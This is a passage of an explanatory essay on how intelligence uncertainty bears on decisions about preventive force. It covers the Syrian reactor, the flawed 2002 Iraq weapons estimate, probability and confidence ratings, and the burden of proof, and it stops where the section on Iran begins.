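# Intelligence uncertainty and the burden of proof for preventive force

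## What preventive force is and what an intelligence estimate says

Preventive force is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability that it might use later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. Israel used it in 1981 when it bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The United States and its allies used it on a far larger scale when they invaded Iraq in 2003. A government that orders such an attack relies on an estimate of the rival's capability (what it can do now, or could do by a given date) and intent (what it has decided to do, or would decide to do once able). Either half of the estimate can be wrong. Disputes over preventive force therefore tend to be about how good the intelligence was, how likely a threat must be to justify an attack, and who should have to prove the threat. Most of the cases so far involve nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Since 2025 strategists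 have also asked whether a state could sabotage a rival's artificial intelligence project on similar grounds.

### Prevention and preemption

A state uses preemptive force when it attacks to forestall an enemy attack it believes is imminent. The usual example is the Six-Day War of 1967, which Israel began by striking Egypt and then Syria to avert a coordinated assault. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force by Karl Mueller and colleagues, distinguishes prevention from preemption by motive. A state preempts because it would rather strike first than second, and it attacks preventively because it would rather fight sooner than later.

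Clear cases of preemption are very rare, and the 1967 war is arguably the only one in a century. Preventive motives are more common. In 1914 German leaders believed that a major European war was coming and that Russia, then industrialising fast, would soon be too strong to defeat. That belief, which rested on an overestimate of how fast Russia was growing, helped push Europe into war.

International law has traditionally applied an imminence test. A state may strike first in self-defence only if it knows, with certainty or near certainty, that its adversary is about to attack. Preemptive force can pass this test, which preventive force usually fails.

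In practice, people use "preemption" and "prevention" loosely. The US government called the 2003 invasion of Iraq "preemption", although Iraq was not poised to attack anyone. Scholars have been no more consistent, according to *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report written for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. In a 1956 book, Alfred Vagts described virtually every case as preventive war, and Richard Tuck later described the same cases as preemption. A cautious leader may also see little difference if a war ten years away looks as inevitable as one due tomorrow. Some attacks have features of both. Israel regarded Iraq's reactor as a distant danger but thought the chance to remove it was about to pass. But how far away a threat is makes a great difference to the job of intelligence agencies.

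### Why prevention leans harder on intelligence

A state that fears an imminent attack has to assess forces that already exist. Satellites can photograph troops at a border, and analysts can count them. It is harder to tell preparations for an invasion from an exercise or a bluff, because an army can make visible preparations before its government has committed to an attack.

A state considering a preventive attack has much less to photograph, because it must forecast weapons that its rival has not built and a decision that the rival's leaders may not have made. RAND describes this as a shift from collecting current intelligence to prediction, and traces the uncertainty to two sources. One is secrecy, which better spying can overcome. The other is that the future is not yet determined, so spying cannot reveal, for example, a plan that nobody has made. This second source matters more the further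 ahead the state tries to forecast.

Intelligence analysts distinguish puzzles from mysteries. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, calls a question with a definite answer a puzzle, such as how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) a plant holds. What the government intends to do with the uranium, or how it would respond to sanctions, is a mystery. Capability questions are often puzzles, while intent questions are mostly mysteries. Treverton warns that analysts are tempted to turn mysteries into puzzles. The temptation is understandable, since they can make progress on a puzzle by gathering more facts.

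Leaders do not always recognize how hard it is to judge a rival's long-run intent. RAND observes that this can seem easier than judging the rival's plans for next week, because people stop looking for specific plans and reason from the character of the regime, its ideology or its ruler. Such beliefs may be right, but hardly any single report could overturn them. If the weapon is terrible enough, a government may use preventive force because it thinks the rival might attack, even if it does not believe the rival will. Prevention does give analysts more time than preemption. With months or years to work, they can check their evidence in ways they could not if they expected an attack at dawn.

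Intelligence agencies may need years to identify a covert reactor. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), intelligence officials described how they identified one that Syria was building in its eastern desert. From 2001 they had signs of contact between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear personnel, and by 2003 they judged that the contact was probably nuclear. In 2005 they learned of a joint project somewhere in the Dayr az Zawr region. They searched satellite images and found a large building near the Euphrates, at a site they called al Kibar, but nothing on the outside marked it as a reactor. It had no visible massive power supply, ventilation or cooling system, and the Syrians had hidden its shape behind thin outer walls and a false roof.

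The agencies did not obtain photographs taken on the ground until the spring of 2007, when they received dozens from inside and outside the building. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls against the satellite images and concluded that the building housed a reactor of the type North Korea had built at Yongbyon to make plutonium. By August it was nearly ready to run. The agencies had taken about as long to identify the building as the Syrians had taken to build it, and they had still not established what Syria meant to do with the plutonium.

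### How the United States writes an estimate

The most formal US answer to such questions is a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). It presents the intelligence agencies' joint judgment and records any dissents. Senior officials or members of Congress usually request one, but the National Intelligence Council, which manages the estimates, can also start one itself.

Treverton reprints the official account of the process as it stood in 2007. A national intelligence officer, who covers a region or subject for the council, first writes terms of reference that set out the questions, divide up the drafting and fix a timetable. The agencies comment on these terms. One or more analysts, often on loan from the CIA, then write a draft, which the council criticises before sending it out.

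In the next stage, which officials call coordination, each agency reviews the draft separately, and then their representatives meet to go through it line by line. These meetings can become heated. For the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, coordination took several rounds of several days each.

During coordination the representatives also decide how much confidence to place in each key judgment. The CIA's clandestine service checks that the draft does not rely on any human source the service has withdrawn or come to doubt. Under rules adopted after the failed 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, the heads of the main collecting agencies must also formally assess how credible their own sources are. The National Intelligence Board then approves the text. The board consists of the agency heads and is chaired by the director of national intelligence, who oversees them. After approval, briefers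 take the estimate to the president. The process normally takes at least several months.

Agencies that disagree with a judgment can have their dissent printed in the estimate. In the Iran estimate, the consensus was that Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015, while the State Department's intelligence bureau thought this unlikely before 2013. Such splits can help readers tell how solid a judgment is. Unanimity is harder to interpret, because sixteen agencies that all trust the same bad source will agree. Line-by-line editing will not expose that problem, which is why the separate review of sources matters.

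### Probability and confidence

A judgment in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) can carry two different ratings, which readers regularly confuse. The first is how likely the event or state of affairs is. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rulebook of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), ties each permitted phrase to a range of probabilities.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
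| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The probability ranges are wide. A "likely" weapons programme may have a probability only slightly above 50 percent or as high as 80 percent, and the difference could matter to a president deciding whether to go to war.

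The second rating, the confidence level, describes how good the basis for the judgment is. In the definitions Treverton reprints from 2007, high confidence generally means analysts have high-quality information or the question allows a solid answer. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not corroborated enough. Low confidence means the information is questionable or fragmentary, or analysts have serious worries about the sources. Even a high-confidence judgment can be false.

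Two people may both put a coin's chance of heads at one half, but with very different confidence if one has tossed it a thousand times and the other has only glanced at it. A run of ten heads should change the second person's estimate much more than the first's. When analysts state low confidence, they are in effect warning that their estimate could change a lot when new information arrives.

Intelligence agencies sometimes judge a claim probable on weak evidence. In January 2025 the CIA assessed with low confidence that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 virus was more likely than a natural one. CBS News reported in *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* that the agency had no new intelligence and had re-analysed what it already held. In the 2007 Iran estimate, the agencies likewise judged with low confidence that Iran "probably" had imported some material usable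 in a weapon. ODNI has since forbidden analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because the combination confused people.

Researchers at the National Intelligence University, a US government school for intelligence officers, wrote in 2019 that despite the rule, agencies still defined confidence differently and most products seemed to default to "moderate". They also saw a problem in the concept itself, because the things that make a judgment probable, such as good sources and sound assumptions, are largely the things that make it well founded. In their examples, which use two invented countries, an analyst can sensibly write with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia. Writing with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade makes no sense, because thin evidence cannot support near certainty. Probability and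 confidence measure different things, but low confidence limits how extreme the probability can reasonably be.

The Syrian reactor shows how both ratings are used in a decision about force. According to the officials at the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, the agencies told President George W. Bush that they had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had long cooperated on nuclear matters. They had medium confidence at the time that North Koreans were helping to build the reactor. They also believed, with low confidence, that it was meant to supply a weapons programme.

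The agencies inferred that the reactor was for weapons because it had no power lines, it suited research less well than facilities Syria already had, and they could think of no other reason to make plutonium at such expense and risk. They had not found the rest of a weapons programme. They knew of no plant near the site for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and a journalist at the briefing objected that the project made no sense without one. An official insisted that low confidence meant the agencies had less evidence, not that they were less sure. That is hard to accept in full. The inference was reasonable, but it depended on ruling out other explanations, and a state that has hidden one building may have purposes that nobody has considered.

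### The two errors

Set against the facts, a decision about preventive force can come out in four ways.

| | The threat is real | The threat is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | The attack removes or delays a real danger | The state fights an unnecessary war |
| **No attack** | The rival gains the capability | The state avoids an unnecessary war |

Two of these outcomes usually begin with a mistaken estimate. A false positive, judging that a rival is building a dangerous capability when it is not, can lead to an unnecessary war. A false negative, judging that a rival is not building one when it is, can lead to an unwelcome surprise. The estimate does not settle the outcome, since a government can attack on slim suspicion or hold back despite strong evidence. If a state becomes more willing to attack on the same evidence, however, it will miss fewer real threats but fight more unnecessary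 wars, so only better intelligence can reduce both.

The errors also differ in how easy they are to discover. If a state holds back and its rival tests a bomb, the false negative is obvious. After an attack, it is harder to tell whether the threat was real because, according to the Office of Net Assessment report, heading off a threat "may destroy the evidence that there was really a threat". Israel bombed the Syrian reactor on 6 September 2007, before the reactor had run or held any fuel. Syria blew up the remains on 10 October, buried the debris and put a new building on top.

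The demolition exposed heavy concrete structures that matched the photographs, which strengthened the case that the building had been a reactor, but the agencies learned little about its purpose. In April 2008 they still had low confidence that the reactor was for weapons, although officials thought that Syria's haste to hide the site hardly suggested innocence. With the reactor gone, the later steps toward a weapon would not follow, whether or not Syria had planned them. An invasion leaves a better record than an air raid because the occupier can search the country, as the United States did in Iraq. Even then, nobody can observe what the defeated government would have decided years later.

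### Burden and standard of proof

When the evidence stays this incomplete, the decision may depend on rules for handling doubt. Courts have two such rules. The burden of proof determines which side must make its case or lose. The standard of proof determines how strong that side's evidence must be.

In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden of proof and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In an ordinary civil suit, the plaintiff carries the burden but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The same evidence can therefore be enough to make a defendant pay damages but not enough to send him to prison. The burden can also shift while the charge stays the same. In many courts, for example, a defendant who pleads insanity has to prove it.

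The burden of proof matters most when the evidence for a threat is inconclusive. A state that must prove the threat before attacking would then have to hold back, but if the suspected state must prove its innocence, the same doubt can lead to war. The standard of proof is a separate choice, and could be a minimum probability, a minimum confidence level or both. The comparison with a court is limited because a trial mostly concerns past acts, and a judge with no stake in the result hears both sides. A government considering a preventive attack is both prosecutor and judge, usually relies on secret evidence, and bases much of its case on what the other state might do in the future.

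Bush set his own standard of proof for attacking Syria. According to Ynetnews, he recalled in his memoir telling Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign nation unless his intelligence agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program". They had already told him they believed it was one, but that evidently was not enough, and their low confidence seems to have counted heavily. He also feared a severe reaction to a bombing without warning, and he proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Olmert was disappointed, and Israel, which regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence, bombed the reactor without asking for American approval. A government that expects a missed weapons program to destroy it has reason to accept weaker proof than one that expects to survive the mistake.

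## Estimating capability: Iraq's weapons before 2003

When President Bush declined to attack the Syrian reactor in 2007, he had already fought one preventive war based on a mistaken estimate. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks in the early 1990s and had not tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991.

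Much of what is publicly known about the error comes from the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq. The commission, which Bush appointed and which is also known as the Robb-Silberman commission after its chairmen, reported in 2005 that the agencies had relied heavily on a shipment of aluminium tubes, a single human source and satellite pictures of tanker trucks. Reports about uranium from Niger mattered much less to the estimate but became notorious when Bush used the claim in a speech.

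### The lesson of 1991

In November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had pursued several methods of enriching uranium and had come much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. They had also missed most of its biological weapons. Before the war they judged Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. After Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, defected in 1995, Iraq admitted making about 30,000 litres.

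Analysts knew that they had underestimated Iraq and that Iraq had lied, but they remained fairly cautious through the 1990s. They thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, and in 1997 they admitted that they could not tell whether that period had begun. Inspectors left in 1998, after Iraq stopped cooperating. In December 2000 the agencies still saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to restart its nuclear programme.

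### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium-alloy tubes. The CIA concluded that the tubes were most likely meant to be rotors, the part of a centrifuge that holds uranium gas and spins it at great speed, and that they were "compelling evidence" of a renewed enrichment programme. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialises in conventional weapons, strengthened the CIA's confidence by advising that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies.

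The Department of Energy, which has the US government's main nuclear expertise, disagreed. Its specialists thought the tubes were too narrow and too thick-walled to make good rotors, and that Iraq more likely wanted them for an 81-millimetre rocket, the Nasser 81. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, accepted this view.

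The dispute was largely technical, and the agencies could have settled much of it. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Army centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the rocket's dimensions, although the Department of Energy had circulated them within the government in August 2001. Iraq had probably copied the rocket from an Italian model, and a CIA officer suggested obtaining the Italian specifications, but according to the WMD Commission, the CIA rejected the request in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

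The case that the tubes were for centrifuges was weak, but less so than the case that they were not for rockets. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory indicated that tubes of this width could enrich uranium, though inefficiently. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this kind to make one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the Department of Energy pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many. CIA analysts replied that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was poor, and that its only home-grown centrifuges had used aluminium rotors. This was reasonable evidence that Iraq could build centrifuges from the tubes, but much weaker evidence that it was doing so, since the tubes fitted the rocket exactly.

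Analysts also interpreted minor details as support for the centrifuge theory. In the estimate, they treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how badly Iraq wanted the tubes. But when the Department of Energy asked an American manufacturer for a quote on tubes with looser tolerances, the manufacturer quoted $19.27 each.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for rockets and found no programme to build a centrifuge of that size. But it also found that shortly before the war Iraq was accepting lower-quality, locally made tubes for the same rockets while still demanding high precision from foreign suppliers. The group attributed this mostly to bureaucratic inefficiency and to engineers who feared their superiors and tightened the specifications to look as if they were fixing the rocket's poor accuracy.

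### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about Iraqi dealings with Niger. One described an agreement for the sale of 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of natural uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, and the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger to investigate. A former prime minister of Niger told Wilson he knew of no such contract. He also said he had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 to discuss trade and had assumed it wanted uranium.

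The agencies mentioned the uranium reports in the body of the October estimate but kept them out of its main conclusions, and INR called the claims "highly dubious". Only the Department of Energy gave them much weight. Iraq already held about 500 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA checked once a year. A secret purchase would therefore have mattered mainly as evidence of a secret programme.

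About a week after the agencies finished the estimate, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents that supposedly recorded an Iraqi deal to buy African uranium. INR soon raised serious doubts about them, but the CIA did not examine them critically for months. In January 2003, Bush told Congress that Britain had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Africa. The IAEA recognised the documents as forgeries as soon as it reviewed them. One gave the date of a meeting as Wednesday, 7 July 2000, which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew its reports on the deal in April 2003, after US troops had entered Iraq.

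### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The judgment on biological weapons depended almost entirely on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile facilities. The service passed on his statements but would not let Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, distributed almost 100 reports from him. Its officers saw their role as passing on information and did not try to check whether he was truthful.

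Curveball's account was plausible. Iraq had an obvious reason to make its laboratories mobile, since inspectors could visit fixed ones, and experts thought the design he described would work. Largely because of his account, the agencies went from judging that Iraq could have biological weapons to judging with high confidence that it did.

Three other sources seemed to support him, with one report each. DIA had warned in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report, and analysts kept using it. Another of the three withdrew his story after the war.

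The CIA had several reasons to doubt Curveball himself. An American officer who met him in May 2000 found him apparently hung over and speaking excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said that he spoke none. In 2001 analysts learned that satellite images showed a wall across the route that his trucks supposedly took. They speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. A CIA division chief said that a representative of the foreign service told him over lunch in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball had suffered a breakdown and might be inventing his story.

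In December 2002 a CIA operations officer argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball and that the agency should not rely on him. An analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated, and her view prevailed. Officials later disagreed about who had been told of the doubts. The division chief recalled raising the problem with CIA director George Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin. McLaughlin did not remember this, and Tenet denied discussing it. The WMD Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard some version of the doubts, but found no sign that anyone told Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used Curveball's claims when he presented the American case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

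After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret project began. He had also been outside Iraq during a fatal laboratory accident he claimed to have witnessed. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports two months later. US forces had captured two trailers that looked like the mobile laboratories he had described, but the Survey Group found that the Iraqis had almost certainly built them to make hydrogen.

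### Chemical weapons and the tanker trucks

In early 2002 the agencies believed that Iraq had between 10 and 100 tons of chemical agents and had not resumed large-scale production. By October they believed that it had probably stocked 100 to 500 tons, much of it made in the previous year. They based the change mainly on satellite images.

From the spring of 2002, analysts saw distinctive tanker trucks at ammunition depots and other suspect sites, of a kind Iraq had regularly used when moving chemical weapons in the 1980s. They inferred that the trucks were again a sign of chemical weapons, that the number of shipments meant Iraq had already distributed the weapons to its forces, and that it must therefore have restarted production. The WMD Commission called this "layering", because analysts built each judgment on the last without carrying the uncertainty forward. If each of three such inferences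 has an 80 percent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all three are right is only 51 percent.

The analysts had also misread the increase in activity. In March 2002, the United States began photographing suspect Iraqi sites much more often and added depots it had rarely photographed before. Analysts may have seen some of the extra trucks only because they had more pictures. Imagery specialists later re-examined one of the most suspicious sites, the Al Musayyib barracks, and concluded that the trucks there were doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

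The three weapons judgments were also not independent of one another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports reversed that shift, because the analysts reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

### What the October 2002 estimate concluded

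The agencies had never before written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's unconventional weapons, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report. In September 2002, as Congress debated military action, senators requested one within three weeks. The agencies held one long coordination session instead of the several they might normally have held. The officials in charge did not think the haste had changed the conclusions, but the government's expert committee on nuclear intelligence never met to discuss the aluminum tubes during those weeks.

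The National Intelligence Estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002), which the White House released in 2003, gives the agencies' confidence in some of the main conclusions.

| Judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Iraq is continuing, and in some areas expanding, its weapons programmes | High |
| US intelligence is not detecting portions of these programmes | High |
| Iraq has chemical and biological weapons, and missiles that break UN limits | High |
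| Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within months to a year of getting enough fissile material | High |
| Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate |
| When Saddam would use his weapons | Low |
| Whether he would secretly attack the United States, or share weapons with al-Qaeda in desperation | Low |

How soon Iraq could build a nuclear weapon depended on where it got its fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb. It could have a weapon within a year if it bought the material abroad, but probably not before 2007 to 2009 if it had to make its own. The agencies thought 2005 to 2007 much less likely, because Iraq would have had to obtain suitable tubes that year and already have all the other equipment and expertise.

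INR dissented from the main nuclear judgment. It thought that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to obtain related capabilities, but that the evidence did not "add up to a compelling case" for a full programme, so it refused to predict a date. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, partly because of the Niger reports. The head of Air Force intelligence doubted the majority's view that Iraq was building small drones to spread biological agents, and thought they were mainly for reconnaissance. The Survey Group's findings later supported the Air Force on the drones and the Department of Energy on the tubes.

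A reader could easily have missed how much these dissents mattered, because the phrase "most agencies" counted every agency equally, even though the Department of Energy knew far more about centrifuges than most of the others. The agencies correctly judged, however, that Iraq was building missiles that exceeded the UN's 150-kilometre range limit.

### Silence as evidence

As the table shows, the agencies had high confidence that they were missing parts of Iraq's weapons programmes. This suspicion had been reasonable since 1991, but it also let analysts explain any failed search. The CIA told one senior policymaker that years of fruitless searches for the mobile laboratories indicated that Iraq had hidden them well.

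A search that finds no weapons should not make an analyst more confident that Iraq has them, however good Iraq is at hiding them, because inspectors are certain to find none if none exist. Suppose an analyst believes there is a 90 percent chance that Iraq has hidden weapons, and expects a search to miss them half the time. If a search finds nothing, the analyst should lower the estimate to about 82 percent. After three independent searches that find nothing, it should be about 53 percent. An analyst who thinks Iraq can hide weapons perfectly can justify leaving the estimate at 90 percent, but not raising it.

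The WMD Commission found that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have weapons. CIA nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation. In twelve years the agencies produced no paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his stocks. He had ordered their destruction in 1991 and kept it secret, partly so that Iran would not learn how weak he was.

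UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and could test the intelligence on its weapons. IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, reported that his teams had looked for mobile laboratories and found food-testing vehicles but no evidence of banned activity. They had also found missiles that exceeded the range limit, which Iraq was destroying under supervision. Blix said he could not certify that Iraq had disarmed because it had still not accounted for some of its old stocks. Kerr's *Contrasting Views on Iraq's WMD* later compared the October estimate with the inspectors' reports.

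None of this led the agencies to reconsider their main conclusions. In January 2003 they repeated that Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents. In February the CIA listed 21 biological agents that it thought Iraq could use, and it still held that the tubes were for centrifuges. The agencies did back away from one claim, that Iraq's attempt to buy mapping software strongly suggested it was looking into drone attacks on the United States. Three months of inspections could not have cleared Iraq completely, but they had tested the estimate's most specific claims, and the results had gone against them.

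### What the inquiries blamed

The inquiries largely agreed on the facts. As Treverton recounts, the Senate Intelligence Committee accused the CIA's leaders in 2004 of "groupthink", of being too cautious to send spies into Iraq, and of failing to tell policymakers how weak their information was. The WMD Commission called the episode a major intelligence failure. It considered the analysts' suspicion that Iraq had weapons reasonable, but blamed them for letting it harden into a presumption and for hiding how thin the evidence was. The president's daily briefings made this worse, because their headlines were alarming and their repeated articles seemed to confirm one another even when they came from the same source.

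The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam meant to resume chemical weapons work once UN sanctions ended, and it found signs that he was still interested in a nuclear programme. But his ability to build a nuclear bomb had been declining since 1991, while the intelligence agencies believed it was growing.

Britain's Chilcot inquiry, which reported in 2016, similarly concluded that the government had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify. It said the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces Britain's formal assessments, should have told Prime Minister Tony Blair that the intelligence had not established beyond doubt that Iraq was still producing such weapons.

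### Political pressure and public claims

Critics of the war often say that the Bush administration pushed analysts into giving it the answer it wanted, but improper pressure can be hard to tell from ordinary scrutiny. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) describes an ideal relationship in which analysts feel free to deliver bad news and policymakers feel free to criticise work they find sloppy or unhelpful. A vice president who keeps asking questions about Niger could be doing his job or making his wishes known.

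The WMD Commission questioned the analysts involved, and all of them denied that political pressure had changed their judgments. The CIA's ombudsman had also concluded that it had not. Several foreign intelligence services that did not answer to Bush also thought that Iraq possessed banned weapons. Their agreement counts against the charge of political pressure, but less strongly than if they had worked independently, because the services had been sharing reports with one another, sometimes without revealing the source.

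People also judge their own independence poorly. A senior intelligence officer described a climate in which analysts increasingly expected war. A Department of Energy analyst denied that anyone had pressed his department, but admitted that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. Two CIA analysts who later pushed for corrections said that the agency made them leave their unit. But in 2004 only 17 percent of analysts in that unit reported that some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23 percent across the CIA's analytical branch. Pressure to conform seems to have been real but not limited to work on Iraq. Nobody has shown that an official ordered a false judgment, and the errors over the tubes and Curveball can be adequately explained without such an order.

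The evidence that officials overstated the findings in public is stronger. The WMD Commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, so its verdict does not settle this question. On 7 October 2002 Bush warned that the United States could not wait for final proof that might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud". The agencies had just told him, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was likely to have a bomb in five to seven years. In September he had said that one could not distinguish between al-Qaeda and Saddam. The agencies judged that Iraq was for now avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States, and that Saddam might turn to al-Qaeda if he was desperate enough. Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence officer on the Middle East, argued in an article quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) that this judgment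 counted against invading, because nothing was more likely than an invasion to make Saddam desperate.

Payne (2005), in *Deliberating Preventive War*, argues that the administration distorted the public debate over Iraq's supposed nuclear threat. Officials had access to secret evidence and the authority of their posts, so voters could not easily check what officials left out. The intelligence agencies contributed to the distortion. Their classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), began "Iraq has continued", which presented a judgement as fact. The Australian parliament later published a comparison of the two texts that marks the words missing from the public version.

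Officials had less need to exaggerate the chemical and biological threat, because the agencies had already exaggerated it. Tenet himself told senators in September 2002 that "we know" Iraq could make biological agents in mobile units. An official who accurately repeated the estimate's claims about these weapons would still have misled the public.

### Whether better analysis would have changed the answer

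Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University who studied the failure, argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less confident but would not have reversed their conclusion. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied about his programmes and obstructed inspectors despite the great harm to his country, and the most natural explanation was that he had something to hide. In a published exchange with Powers, a writer on intelligence, Jervis said he would have liked to blame Bush and Cheney for the faulty estimate, but his research had persuaded him that doing so excuses the intelligence agencies too easily and encourages people to expect too much of future estimates.

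Much of the evidence supports him. Saddam's generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons. Some still did not believe it when the war began, so even a spy in Saddam's inner circle might not have convinced Washington.

One way to test the argument is to remove the evidence that careful checking would have discredited before the war. That leaves roughly what the agencies believed before they learned of the tubes, Curveball and the trucks.

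| Weapons | Earlier view | October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No major steps to restart the programme | Programme restarted, bomb likely by 2007 to 2009 | Programme ended in 1991 |
| Biological | Probably continuing work, no reliable evidence of production | Has weapons and mobile production units | Stocks destroyed in 1991 and 1992, no mobile units |
| Chemical | 10 to 100 tons, no large-scale production | 100 to 500 tons, production restarted | Stockpile destroyed in 1991, a few old munitions left |

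Jervis is largely right about chemical and biological weapons. The agencies would probably still have suspected that Iraq had hidden stocks, though smaller ones, and would have had little basis for claiming that it had resumed production.

His argument does not work as well for the nuclear programme. The CIA and DIA told the WMD Commission that, without the evidence of the tubes, they would not have judged that Iraq was restarting the programme. A sound analysis of the tubes would have reversed the majority's conclusion. The Department of Energy would have been left to defend it with forged documents and some purchases of ordinary industrial equipment. This point does not depend on hindsight, because INR reached a more cautious view from the same reports at the time. Even INR did not say that Saddam had given up seeking nuclear weapons.

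A government told that Iraq has leftover chemical shells and a dictator who still wants a bomb has much less reason to attack soon than one told to expect an Iraqi bomb within seven years. With the first assessment, Bush might still have invaded, but he would have had a harder time persuading Congress and the public.

### Overestimates and underestimates

Intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme in 1990 and overestimated it in 2002. If they usually erred in one direction, a government could correct for it. The most famous early error was an underestimate. In 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

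Other forecasts are hard to score. Treverton quotes a 1974 estimate in which the agencies had "no doubt" that Iran would seek nuclear weapons if the shah was still alive in the mid-1980s and other countries had gone ahead with theirs. The shah lost power in 1979 and died the next year, so the forecast was never tested. A count of known errors would also be skewed towards underestimates, because those are easier to discover.

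These few cases cannot establish how often agencies underestimate or overestimate a weapons programme, but they suggest when each error is likely. In 1990 the agencies had found only parts of Iraq's programme and underestimated it, much as they took years to identify the Syrian reactor. In 2002 they overestimated the programme of a country they already believed guilty. The first error contributed to the second, because analysts who learned in 1991 how much they had missed were determined not to repeat the mistake. A president who added a few years to every estimate, or subtracted a few from every estimate, would have made one of these errors worse.

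## Estimating intent: Iran from the 2007 estimate to the 2026 war

Before the invasion of Iraq, the US intelligence agencies mainly misjudged what Iraq had. International inspectors visited Iran's main nuclear facilities, so the harder question there was what Iran's leaders had decided to do with them. In May 2005 the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was "determined to develop nuclear weapons". In November 2007 they judged, again with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, more than a year before the 2005 judgement.

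The two judgments can both be true, because a government can stop work on a weapon it still wants. But the agencies admitted in 2007 that Iran seemed less determined to build one than they had been saying. In March 2025 they still judged that Iran had not resumed the programme. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June and went to war with it on 28 February 2026. American officials then publicly disagreed about whether Iran had posed an imminent threat.

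### The 2005 judgment

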